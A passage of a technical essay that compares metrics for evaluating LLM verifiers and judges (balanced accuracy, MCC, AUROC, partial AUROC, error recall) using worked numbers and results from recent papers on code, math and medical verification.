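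Both the correction and the shrinkage argument assume that the verifier has the same TPR and TNR on every generator, which Collot and colleagues list among their limitations. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that when this assumption fails, the comparison between two models can be reversed. He compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw pass rates put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction with one shared set of rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

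Estimating the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler got the right direction from PPI++, which starts from a generator's accuracy on human-labelled answers and refines it with the judge's verdicts. PPI++ put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, about three times the true lead. In mathematics the two values of J were closer, at 0.40 and 0.52, yet the shared correction still turned a true difference of 0.3 points into −8.9. A J measured on one generator is therefore a weak basis for comparing it with another without labelled outputs from both.

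### Choosing between judges

Collot and colleagues give two examples of choosing a judge, both from proprietary data. In the first, 8.3% of 1,000 responses violate a rule. The table lists their recall as TNR and their specificity as TPR. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2/(1/precision + 1/recall). The F1 scores here treat violations as the positive class and are calculated from the published counts. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes.

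| | TNR | TPR | Raw accuracy | F1 | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Judge B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Judge B scores higher than Judge A on every measure that depends on the share of violations. But Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A, whose J is 0.61, compared with 0.49 for Judge B.

They then tested the metrics in a simulation of 100,000 scenarios. Each scenario had three judges and five models, with violation rates drawn evenly from 1% to 50%. The best judge was the one that ordered the most pairs of models correctly. For each metric, calculated on a simulated golden set, the table shows how often it selected that judge and the average loss in ranking accuracy from following it.

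| Metric | Best judge selected | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Raw accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Balanced accuracy also had the smallest loss when Collot and colleagues varied the share of violations in the golden set. The loss from using raw accuracy was more than twice as large on sets with fewer than 5% violations as on roughly balanced sets.

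The size of these gaps depends on an unrealistic pool of judges. The simulation draws each judge's two rates independently and evenly from 0 to 1, so half of the judges are worse than guessing and tend to rank the models backwards. In one scenario in eight, all three judges are worse than guessing. Such a judge can still have the highest raw accuracy. With 8.3% violations, a judge that catches 5% of them and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable responses has an accuracy of 83%, while one that catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% has an accuracy of only 72%. A developer's real candidates would nearly all beat guessing and differ less from each other. The simulation also gives each judge the same rates on all five models, but the rates of Fiedler's judges differed between models. The paper also reports different sample sizes for the same results. The main text gives 200 responses per model and a golden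 set of 800, while the appendix gives 2,000 for both.

### F1 and the Matthews correlation

F1 depends on the error rate because precision does. Macro-F1 treats the two classes alike, but each of its halves still contains a precision.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between verdicts and true labels, with both coded as 0 or 1. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, show that it equals J multiplied by a factor that compares the mix of outputs with the mix of verdicts:

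MCC = J × √(p(1 − p)/(q(1 − q))).

The next table applies these measures to the verifier with TPR = 0.90 and TNR = 0.60. The figures are calculated.

| Generator accuracy p | F1, correct outputs | F1, errors | Macro-F1 | MCC | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
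| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

The two F1 scores move in opposite directions as the generator becomes very accurate, so a paper's choice of positive class can determine whether its verifier seems to improve or decline. At p = 0.95, accepting every answer would score 0.97 on the first F1, which is higher than the verifier's score.

Chicco and colleagues nevertheless recommend the MCC for most purposes, because it is high only when TPR, TNR and both precisions are high. They describe a classifier that accepts 90,000 of 100,000 positive cases and rejects 9 of the only 10 negative ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.90, but only 9 of its 10,009 rejections are correct, and its MCC is 0.03.

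However, they recommend J for comparisons between data sets with different mixes. In their example, a classifier with both rates at 0.7 has an MCC of 0.4 on a balanced set, while a better one with both rates at 0.8 has an MCC of 0.3 on a set with 5% positive cases. They also imagine students who copy some of the answers to a yes/no exam and guess the rest. J equals the share they copied, whatever the proportion of "yes" answers, but the MCC can differ from it. *Mind your prevalence!* gives a case in which the MCC rises although TPR and TNR both fall, and proposes calculating the MCC as if half the cases belonged to each class. For the verifier in the table, this balanced MCC is always 0.52.

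The MCC does have an advantage for ranking generators, the task that Collot and colleagues set. Any verifier with a positive J would rank them correctly given unlimited outputs, but in a finite sample acceptance rates vary by chance, which can hide a difference that the verifier has shrunk. With n outputs per generator, the standard error of an acceptance rate is √(q(1 − q)/n). For two generators of similar accuracy, the ratio of the measured difference, J × (p₂ − p₁), to the random error equals the MCC times the ratio that a perfect verifier would achieve. The verifier with the highest MCC at the relevant error rate is therefore the best at detecting a small difference, even if another has a higher J.

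This changes how to read the second case in Collot and colleagues' paper, in which 200 of 1,000 responses are violations. Judge A catches 50 of them and raises 20 false alarms. Judge B catches 40 and raises none, so its flag precision is perfect. Balanced accuracy is 0.61 for A and 0.60 for B, and Collot and colleagues treat A as the right choice. But A's MCC is 0.35 and B's is 0.41. Suppose the developer uses the judges to compare two models that violate the rule in 20% and 25% of responses, with 1,000 responses from each. Judge A would show a slightly larger difference between the models, but it would order them correctly about 83% of the time, compared with about 86% for Judge B. In the paper's first case, the two judges' MCCs are almost equal, at 0.43 and 0.42.

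For this task, a developer could measure TPR and TNR on the golden set and then calculate the MCC at the models' expected error rate. Because the MCC depends on the error rate, it is unsuitable for judging whether a verifier gets worse when a strong generator replaces a weak one, and J is the better choice for that comparison.

### When the two kinds of mistake have different costs

A developer may also care about the individual verdicts, for example because each flag goes to a human reviewer. In the second case, Judge A catches 10 more violations but raises 20 more false alarms, so it is the better judge only if missing a violation is more than twice as bad as raising a false alarm.

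In balanced accuracy, the weight of a missed violation relative to a false alarm depends on how common violations are. With 200 violations and 800 acceptable responses, one missed violation lowers the score as much as four false alarms. In general the ratio is p/(1 − p), where p is the share of acceptable responses, so it reaches 99 when the generator is right 99% of the time. A missed error may well be serious, but it does not normally become more serious just because errors are rarer. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that safety teams may put recall of violations first, and they advise inspecting both rates alongside the combined score.

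Another solution is to cap the rate of one type of error and measure the other. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) does this for mathematical proofs. It limits the share of valid solutions that a verifier may reject, sets the threshold using valid solutions alone, and reports the TNR. A verifier that exceeds the limit scores zero. The result does not depend on the mix of valid and invalid solutions, and the user chooses the trade-off explicitly.

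### The harmonic mean of the two rates

Papers on checking mathematics often combine TPR and TNR by taking their harmonic mean, 2 × TPR × TNR/(TPR + TNR). ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark for finding errors in step-by-step solutions, called this measure "F1", although it does not use precision. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of competition problems, renamed it "Balanced F1" to avoid confusion and reports it next to balanced accuracy.

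Newer work has not settled on one average. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) and *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), both about checking proofs, use the harmonic mean. *VerifierBench*, the benchmark for programs that check AI agents' work, uses J. (The proof-checking part of *AdvancedMathBench* is also named VerifierBench, but it is a separate test.)

Both averages are free of the error rate, since they use only TPR and TNR. They differ in how they treat a gap between the two:

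harmonic mean = balanced accuracy − (TPR − TNR)²/(4 × balanced accuracy).

The harmonic mean's penalty for unequal rates can reverse a ranking. When *AdvancedMathBench* scores only the verdicts, GPT-5.2 accepts 66.9% of valid proofs and rejects 65.0% of invalid ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview accepts 94.0% and rejects 49.0%. GPT-5.2 leads by harmonic mean, 65.9 to 64.4, but Gemini leads by balanced accuracy, 71.5 to 66.0.

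The harmonic mean is low for a verifier that passes nearly everything, which is useful if both rates must be adequate. But it has no fixed value for guessing. A coin flip scores 0.50, while a verifier with TPR = 0.95 and TNR = 0.30 scores 0.46, even though its verdicts carry information. Unlike J, the harmonic mean also doesn't measure how much of a difference between generators the verifier preserves. It changes more than balanced accuracy when the threshold shifts. In the earlier moving-threshold example, it would fall from 0.77 to 0.39 between p = 0.50 and p = 0.90, while balanced accuracy falls only to 0.61.

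### Seven judges of the same programs

An experiment in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) shows how much balanced accuracy can change the assessment of verifiers on real data, and what it leaves unresolved. The paper studied panels of language models that vote on whether programs are correct. Seven models each wrote solutions to 463 problems from the programming benchmarks HumanEval+ and MBPP+, producing 3,241 programs. Seven other models judged every program without running it. The full test suites determined which programs counted as correct, and 80.4% passed.

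Shu reports each judge's reject rate, raw accuracy and MCC. The other columns below are calculated from these figures and the 80.4% base rate.

| Judge | Reject rate | Raw accuracy | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5-Turbo | 10.5% | 87.2% | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku | 20.9% | 79.0% | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 23.5% | 80.4% | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
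| Qwen3-max | 29.2% | 72.8% | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.1% | 73.7% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | 64.2% | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 52.6% | 58.5% | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.25 |

The correlation between reject rate and raw accuracy is −0.99, so on these programs a judge's accuracy reflects little besides how often it rejects. Shu attributes much of this to the base rate, which favors lenient judges. With balanced accuracy the correlation weakens to −0.61. If reject rate and balanced accuracy were unrelated, a sample of seven judges would still show a correlation at least that strong about one time in seven.

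Shu argues that the lenient judges were also better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, because the MCC, which he describes as robust to the base rate, still correlates with reject rate at −0.85. This argument is weakened by the fact that the MCC equals J multiplied by a factor that itself depends on the reject rate. At p = 0.804, the factor is 1.30 for GLM-5-Turbo, which rejects a tenth of the programs, and 0.79 for Doubao-Seed-1.6, which rejects half.

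His conclusion may still be right, because balanced accuracy depends on each judge's threshold. GLM-5-Turbo has a lower balanced accuracy than Kimi-K2.6, but under the two-bell-curve model its rates imply a d′ of 1.85, compared with 1.31 for Kimi. GLM-5-Turbo would then be a much better discriminator, with a threshold so low that it lets most errors through. If both thresholds were halfway between the curves, the model would predict balanced accuracies of 0.82 for GLM and 0.74 for Kimi. Across all seven judges, the correlation between d′ and reject rate is about −0.80.

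These estimates again assume two equally wide bell curves, which Shu's accept-or-reject verdicts cannot test.

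## The case for AUROC

With graded scores from Shu's seven judges, we could check directly whether GLM-5-Turbo is a good discriminator with a low threshold. Unlike balanced accuracy, the AUROC calculated from those scores would not depend on each judge's threshold.

The generator's error rate does not affect AUROC either. Rarer errors leave fewer pairs of correct and wrong outputs to compare, which makes the estimate less certain but does not change its expected value. In the moving-threshold example, AUROC therefore stayed at 0.856 while balanced accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. AUROC also stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, as might happen when a newer generator writes more polished solutions.

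Collot and colleagues, who recommend balanced accuracy, agree that AUROC does not depend on the error rate. In their data, J correlated more strongly with AUROC (0.88) than with F1 (0.56). They see J's main advantage as practical, because it needs only verdicts, which are often all a human reviewer gives.

### Verdicts and scores from the same judge

A verifier that only accepts or rejects gives a single point on the ROC plot, and its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy. AUROC therefore adds nothing to balanced accuracy unless the verifier gives graded scores.

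Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, collected both verdicts and scores. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss, wrote programs for LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, and BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries. Each model then judged its own programs with a single word, "Yes" or "No". The verdict was the word with the higher probability, and the score was the probability of "Yes". A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests.

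The TPR and TNR columns below are calculated from the published acceptance rates and balanced accuracies. The "implied" AUROC is the value the two-bell-curve model predicts from those two rates, and the last column is the AUROC Campos and colleagues measured from the scores.

| Judge and benchmark | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | Implied AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
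| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss, LiveCodeBench | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| gpt-oss, BigCodeBench | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

gpt-oss has about the same balanced accuracy on the two benchmarks, but its AUROC is noticeably higher on LiveCodeBench, where its threshold is so strict that it rejects half of the correct programs. The model with equally wide curves predicts the measured AUROC to within 0.04 in all four cases, which somewhat supports the estimates made from Shu's verdicts. The verdict figures come from one of three divisions of the problems, while the measured AUROC averages all three, so small differences mean little.

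Balanced accuracy and AUROC are on different scales. Even with the best threshold, the verifier with d′ = 1.5 has a balanced accuracy of 0.77 and an AUROC of 0.856. An AUROC above the balanced accuracy is normal and does not show that the threshold is wrong.

### How to get graded scores from a language model

The probability of the verdict word is the score that takes the least compute, because the model calculates it anyway, but it isn't available from verifiers that return only text. Reasoning before the verdict can improve the score. When gpt-oss reasoned before judging 498 programs, its AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its balanced accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8%, using about 1,100 extra tokens per program.

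A second method is to ask for a numerical rating. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to reason about an answer and then rate its correctness from 0 to 10. Whole-number ratings produce many ties, so they repeated the process five times for each answer and averaged the ratings, which increased the number of possible scores from 11 to 51.

Another option is to ask for a verdict several times, or ask several judges, and use the share that accept as the score. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* uses eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Averaging removes random variation between verdicts but not errors that the judges share. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If every call repeats the first verdict, the share is always 0 or 1, and its AUROC is again the balanced accuracy.

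Extra votes can also act like a change of threshold. One call to a randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. A majority vote over nine calls accepted 95.5% and 53.4%. The extra calls made the verifier more lenient but left its balanced accuracy at 0.71.

### Pooled and within-problem AUROC

Most benchmarks contain many problems, so an AUROC calculated over all their outputs compares solutions to different problems. A verifier can do well on such comparisons by recognising which problems are easy.

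Suppose a generator makes ten attempts at an easy problem and gets nine right, then makes ten attempts at a hard problem and gets one right. The verifier scores every solution to the easy problem 0.9 and every solution to the hard problem 0.2. The 10 correct and 10 wrong solutions form 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the correct solution is to the easy problem and the wrong one is to the hard problem, so the correct one scores higher. In 18 pairs, both solutions are to the same problem and tie. In the remaining pair, the wrong solution scores higher. Each tie counts as half, so the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although the verifier cannot distinguish a correct solution from a wrong one within either problem.

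Now suppose that the generator gets better at the hard problem while the verifier gives the same scores as before:

| Correct attempts, easy problem | Correct attempts, hard problem | Generator accuracy p | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The pooled AUROC falls to chance because the verifier's estimate of which problem is harder no longer helps separate correct outputs from wrong ones. AUROC is independent of the error rate only if the distribution of scores stays fixed for correct outputs and for wrong outputs. A generator that improves more on some problems than on others changes both distributions.

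The pooled figure is a weighted average. Let A(g, h) be the probability that a correct solution to problem g scores higher than a wrong solution to problem h, with ties counted as half. Then

pooled AUROC = sum over all g and h of c(g) × w(h) × A(g, h),

where c(g) is the share of all correct outputs that come from problem g, and w(h) is the share of all wrong outputs that come from problem h. Only the terms with g = h compare solutions to the same problem, and they carry little weight. If a benchmark has 500 problems with equally many attempts at each, at most one pair in 500 comes from a single problem.

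Pooling can also make a verifier look worse. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) describes a score that ranks outputs perfectly within every group but adds a different large constant to each group's scores. With four groups of equal size, each with half its outputs correct, the pooled AUROC is only 0.625.

They also examined 35 measures of a language model's uncertainty on 11,019 answers from four question-answering tasks. In the half of the data that they kept for confirmation, 66 of the 595 pairs of measures included one that had the higher AUROC on all four tasks but the lower pooled AUROC for some mix of the tasks. All 66 reversals disappeared when they adjusted each measure to have about the same distribution of scores in every task. They looked for any mix that would cause a reversal, so the result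 does not show that reversals are common in practice. Their analysis also holds the error rate within each task constant, whereas a better generator would change it.

### How much pooling matters in practice

Campos and colleagues found a close match to the invented verifier. They trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether its program is correct. One probe read the activations just before the model began to write its program, when it had seen only the problem. Another read them at the last token of the program, and a third when the model judged the finished program. The table gives results for new problems in the same programming language as the training examples.

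| When the probe reads the activations | Qwen3-Coder, pooled | Qwen3-Coder, within problem | gpt-oss, pooled | gpt-oss, within problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any code exists | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| At the end of the program | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| When judging the program | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |

For Qwen3-Coder, a probe without access to the program did as well by pooled AUROC as one with access. Judging by the last row, the Qwen3-Coder probe is slightly better than the gpt-oss probe on pooled data but much worse within problems. The gpt-oss probe's within-problem advantage disappeared when Campos and colleagues tested predictors on a programming language not used in training. Within-problem AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.64 for every method and both models in that test, while pooled AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.81.

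The gap was much smaller for the patch verifier in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, which scored 22 attempts at each of 492 software issues from SWE-bench Verified. Its AUROC was 0.79 when patches from all issues were pooled and 0.75 when only patches for the same issue were compared. An issue's average score had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of attempts that solved it. Even a verifier that judges only the patches should show some correlation, because issues with more correct patches should have higher average scores.

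*Token-Level Verification under Controlled Evaluation* (ICML 2026) reports a larger drop for scores such as entropy, which measures how uncertain a model was about its next token while it wrote a solution. These scores had appeared to reach an AUROC of 0.80 or more in looser evaluations, but they reached 0.60 to 0.75 in a within-problem test on hard mathematics problems. Pooling may not explain the whole drop, because the stricter test also differed in other ways, such as its use of hard problems.

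Even the lower figures overstate what the scores contribute, because they were only 0.00 to 0.17 above the AUROC that the same procedure gave with randomly shuffled labels. Where the difference was 0.00, the procedure produced an AUROC of at least 0.60 by chance.

Such inflation can arise when evaluators see the labels before deciding whether high entropy indicates a wrong answer or a right one. Some try both directions and keep the better result. When the study fixed the direction in advance, the AUROC of entropy at the final token fell from 0.72–0.75 to 0.47–0.48. Reversing a single overall ranking would raise 0.47 only to 0.53, so the evaluators probably chose the direction separately for each problem or small group. With few attempts per problem, choosing this way produces high AUROCs by chance.

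Whether pooled or within-problem AUROC is better depends on how people will use the scores. Pooled AUROC is appropriate for finding the most doubtful outputs across a whole workload, since knowing which problems are hard helps reviewers find them. Within-problem AUROC is appropriate for choosing among several attempts at one problem.

Within-problem AUROC is the safer choice for comparing a verifier across generators because a change in the relative difficulty of problems cannot affect it directly. But it can only use problems with both correct and wrong attempts, and these differ between generators. Campos and colleagues pool all within-problem pairs of one correct and one wrong attempt, which gives most weight to problems that the generator solves about half the time. A problem with five correct attempts out of ten provides 25 pairs, compared with 9 for a problem with nine correct. A comparison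 across generators should therefore use the same problems for each generator and weight those problems equally.

### The ROC curve and repeated sampling

AUROC has a direct practical meaning when a verifier chooses between two attempts at a problem. If the generator's accuracy on that problem is p, both attempts are correct with probability p², and any choice is right. One attempt is correct and the other wrong with probability 2p(1 − p), and the verifier then chooses correctly with a probability equal to its AUROC. The gain over a single attempt is therefore

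p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUROC − p = p(1 − p) × (2 × AUROC − 1).

A verifier with an AUROC of 0.856 raises accuracy from 50% to 68% on a problem that the generator solves half the time. On a problem that the generator solves 98% of the time, a verifier with the same AUROC adds 1.4 percentage points.

Dorner and colleagues extend this result to any number of attempts. They study best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring of N attempts, and rejection sampling, which makes new attempts until one scores above a threshold. In both cases, the final accuracy on a problem depends only on p and the shape of the verifier's ROC curve for that problem. The relevant AUROC is therefore the one computed within each problem. The verifier that only recognised the easy problem had a pooled AUROC of 0.90, but using it with repeated sampling would not improve accuracy.

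With more than two attempts, AUROC is no longer sufficient. As N grows, accuracy approaches

s × p/(s × p + 1 − p),

where s is the slope of the ROC curve at its lower left corner. This part of the curve describes the highest-scoring outputs, and a steep slope means that nearly all of them are correct. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, s is TPR/(1 − TNR), the factor by which acceptance multiplies the odds of correctness.

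The lenient and strict verifiers from the discussion of raw accuracy both have an AUROC of 0.75 when they give only verdicts. The table shows their calculated best-of-N accuracy on a problem that the generator solves half the time, with ties broken at random.

| Verifier | TPR | TNR | One attempt | Two attempts | Eight attempts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
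| Strict | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models. They generated 1,000 answers to each of a small number of questions, estimated the ROC curves and accurately predicted the results of resampling. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers gave almost identical results up to three attempts and then diverged. Across the full GSM8K test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good verifiers with few attempts, but a gap appeared with more. A developer who plans to use many attempts therefore needs to measure the lower left part of the ROC curve directly, because neither AUROC nor a trial with few attempts determines it.

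### Thresholds that nobody would use

A similar objection applies when a verifier flags rare errors. AUROC is the TNR averaged with equal weight over all false alarm rates from 0% to 100%, where the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the verifier rejects. When the generator is right 99% of the time, a false alarm rate above 1% means that most flags are wrong. If reviewers will not tolerate that, 99% of the weight in the average goes to thresholds they would never use.

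The table shows how much this can hide, using three calculated verifiers with the same AUROC of 0.856. In each, the wrong outputs' scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the first column gives the standard deviation of the correct outputs' scores.

| Standard deviation, correct outputs | AUROC | TNR at 1% false alarms | Average TNR from 0% to 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.856 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
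| 1.0 | 0.856 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.856 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

At a false alarm rate of 1%, the first verifier catches half of the errors and the last catches one in seventeen. This is because when a verifier's scores for correct outputs are widely scattered, some are very low, so the threshold must be very low to avoid rejecting those outputs.

Partial AUROC addresses this objection by using only the relevant part of the curve. The last column shows partial AUROC for false alarm rates up to 5%, rescaled so that a perfect verifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0.025. Like the full AUROC, it does not depend directly on the generator's error rate, but it requires choosing a limit on the false alarm rate. A limit that suits a generator with 10% errors may be far too high for one with 1%, so a comparison across generators should use the same limit for all of them.

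An alternative is to limit the share of outputs that reviewers can examine. *Ranking the best instances*, a 2006 paper on ranking methods, considers the part of the ROC curve that covers a fixed share of top-ranked cases. For a verifier, these would be the outputs it ranks as most likely to be wrong. The relevant part of the curve then depends on both the error rate and the verifier. A better verifier fills the reviewers' quota with more errors and fewer false alarms, so its curve is higher but the relevant part covers a narrower range of false alarm rates. The area under that part can therefore be misleading.

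*The VOROS* (2024) instead averages over a range of relative weights for the two kinds of mistake. For each weight, it takes the verifier's threshold with the lowest weighted error and calculates the probability that a random point on the ROC plot would have a higher one. If the range includes every possible weight, a verifier that can't tell correct outputs from incorrect ones scores 0.807, because accepting everything or rejecting everything already gives a lower weighted error than most random points. The appropriate weight for missed errors also depends on how many errors there are, so the appropriate range changes as the generator improves.

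A good AUROC, full or partial, does not guarantee good verdicts either. The patch verifier in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, but filtering a single attempt at a threshold of 0.5 reduced the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. The verifier rejected correct patches when there was no second attempt to replace them. The best policy used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. The same scores can support all these policies, which is a reason to measure discrimination separately from the threshold, but users still have to choose a threshold. Collot and colleagues advise choosing it on labelled outputs not used to evaluate the verifier.

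### The area under the precision-recall curve

Another common measure for rare errors is the area under the precision-recall curve, often calculated as average precision. With errors as the positive class, the curve plots flag precision against TNR at every threshold. It is more sensitive to false alarms than the ROC curve, because precision falls sharply when false alarms outnumber caught errors.

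Collot and colleagues point out that precision also makes the area under the precision-recall curve depend on the error rate. The verifier with d′ = 1.5 has an area of 0.85 when half the outputs are wrong, but only about 0.12 when 1% are wrong. Its AUROC is 0.856 in both cases. The area for guessing equals the error rate, so it also falls, from 0.50 to 0.01. If correct outputs are the positive class, the area for guessing is p, which approaches 1 as the generator improves. Collot and colleagues add that the area can be very uncertain in small test sets.

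*BioPRM* (2026), a system for finding errors in the steps of biological protocols, reports both average precision and AUROC. In its test set, 88.53% of the steps are correct, so random scores would have an average precision of about 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.50. If the protocols had half as many errors, random scores would have an average precision of about 0.06, but their AUROC would still be 0.50.

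## The case for testing only on outputs that contain an error

The simplest way to keep a generator's error rate from affecting its verifier's score is to test the verifier only on incorrect outputs. A researcher collects outputs known to be wrong, shows them to the verifier and reports its error recall (TNR).

The strongest argument for this test is that people use verifiers to catch errors, and error recall measures how often they do. Accepting a wrong output is also often more harmful than rejecting a correct one. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for models that answer questions about medical images. Accepting a wrong answer endorses a false finding, while rejecting a correct one only withholds an endorsement. In the paper's experiments, models also used their own verdicts as feedback over five rounds of self-correction. Depending on the data set,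 between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong and accepted, and the models corrected at most 6%.

Testing on errors alone is also efficient. A random sample of 1,000 outputs from a generator that is right 99% of the time contains about ten errors. If the verifier's true error recall is 0.60, the standard error of the estimate is 0.15 with ten errors and 0.015 with 1,000. Researchers can get 1,000 errors without labeling 100,000 outputs by planting errors in outputs that they believe to be correct.

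### Why error recall needs a false-alarm rate

A verifier that rejects everything has an error recall of 100%, and a real verifier can raise its error recall by rejecting more outputs, whether or not they are correct. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested language models on olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. With a prompt that called for a strict step-by-step check, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs. But they also rejected many more correct ones, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points.

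A verifier can reject a flawed proof without finding its error. To check for this, Naik and colleagues had a language model describe the error in each of 140 flawed proofs and compared the descriptions with the verifier's explanations. With the strictest of twelve specialised prompts, gpt-oss-120b identified the right error in 108 proofs. For all but three proofs, at least one of the twelve prompts identified the right error. But the prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, so for actual verification Naik and colleagues built a panel of twelve calls that accepts a proof if at least eight of them do.

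Error recall alone would be misleading on one of the five data sets in Jin and colleagues' results. On MedXpert-QA, a set of difficult medical questions, their new verification method rejected 57.8% of wrong answers, compared with 43.6% for the strongest existing method. But the published balanced accuracies imply that the new method also accepted fewer correct answers, 45.7% compared with 61.3%, and its balanced accuracy was slightly lower. On the other four data sets, both error recall and balanced accuracy improved.

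Researchers can measure the false-alarm rate on a separate sample of correct outputs, which can be of any size. They can then report error recall at a stated false-alarm rate instead of combining the two into balanced accuracy.

The limit on false alarms can greatly change the result. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, which sets such a limit for mathematical proofs, tested gpt-oss-120b on problems from the Putnam competition for university students. The table shows the share of invalid solutions rejected under three limits.

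| Method | No valid solutions rejected | At most 5% rejected | At most 10% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of repeated verdicts that reject | 0% | 38% | 46% |
| Propose possible errors, then check each one | 0% | 70% | 78% |
| The same, with a specially trained checker | 86% | 90% | 92% |

A single verdict scores zero at every limit because it rejects more than 10% of valid solutions, so the only permitted policy is to accept everything. The strictest limit is the most fragile because one valid solution with a bad score can determine the threshold.

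### Natural errors held fixed

Researchers can compare verifiers on real model errors by showing every verifier the same wrong answers. Jin and colleagues did this with six small open-weight models that accept images. The models answered questions from five medical data sets and produced 20,394 wrong answers. Each model then judged all the wrong answers without being told which model had written them, which produced 122,364 verdicts.

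All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models. Jin and colleagues estimated this with a regression that accounts for differences in how lenient verifiers are and how convincing generators' errors are. The odds of acceptance were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the verifier had written the answer itself. A verifier that accepts half of comparable errors from other models would accept 70% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32, and 90% at 8.53. Error recall measured on other models' mistakes can therefore greatly overstate how well a model will catch its own.

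The regression doesn't explain why this happens. Models may repeat their mistakes when they check an answer. In a separate test, they answered the questions again without seeing their first answer, and 79% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. But a model might also prefer its own answers, right or wrong, and a test on errors alone can't distinguish that preference from a specific difficulty in spotting its own errors.

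Jin and colleagues therefore ran another test with 1,200 answers, half of them correct. On average, the models' preference for their own answers was 7.1 percentage points stronger when the answers were wrong (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). The evidence for individual models was weak, as none of the six differences was statistically significant on the odds scale after correction for multiple tests. MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio in the main experiment, favoured its own wrong answers by 13 points and its own correct answers by 14.

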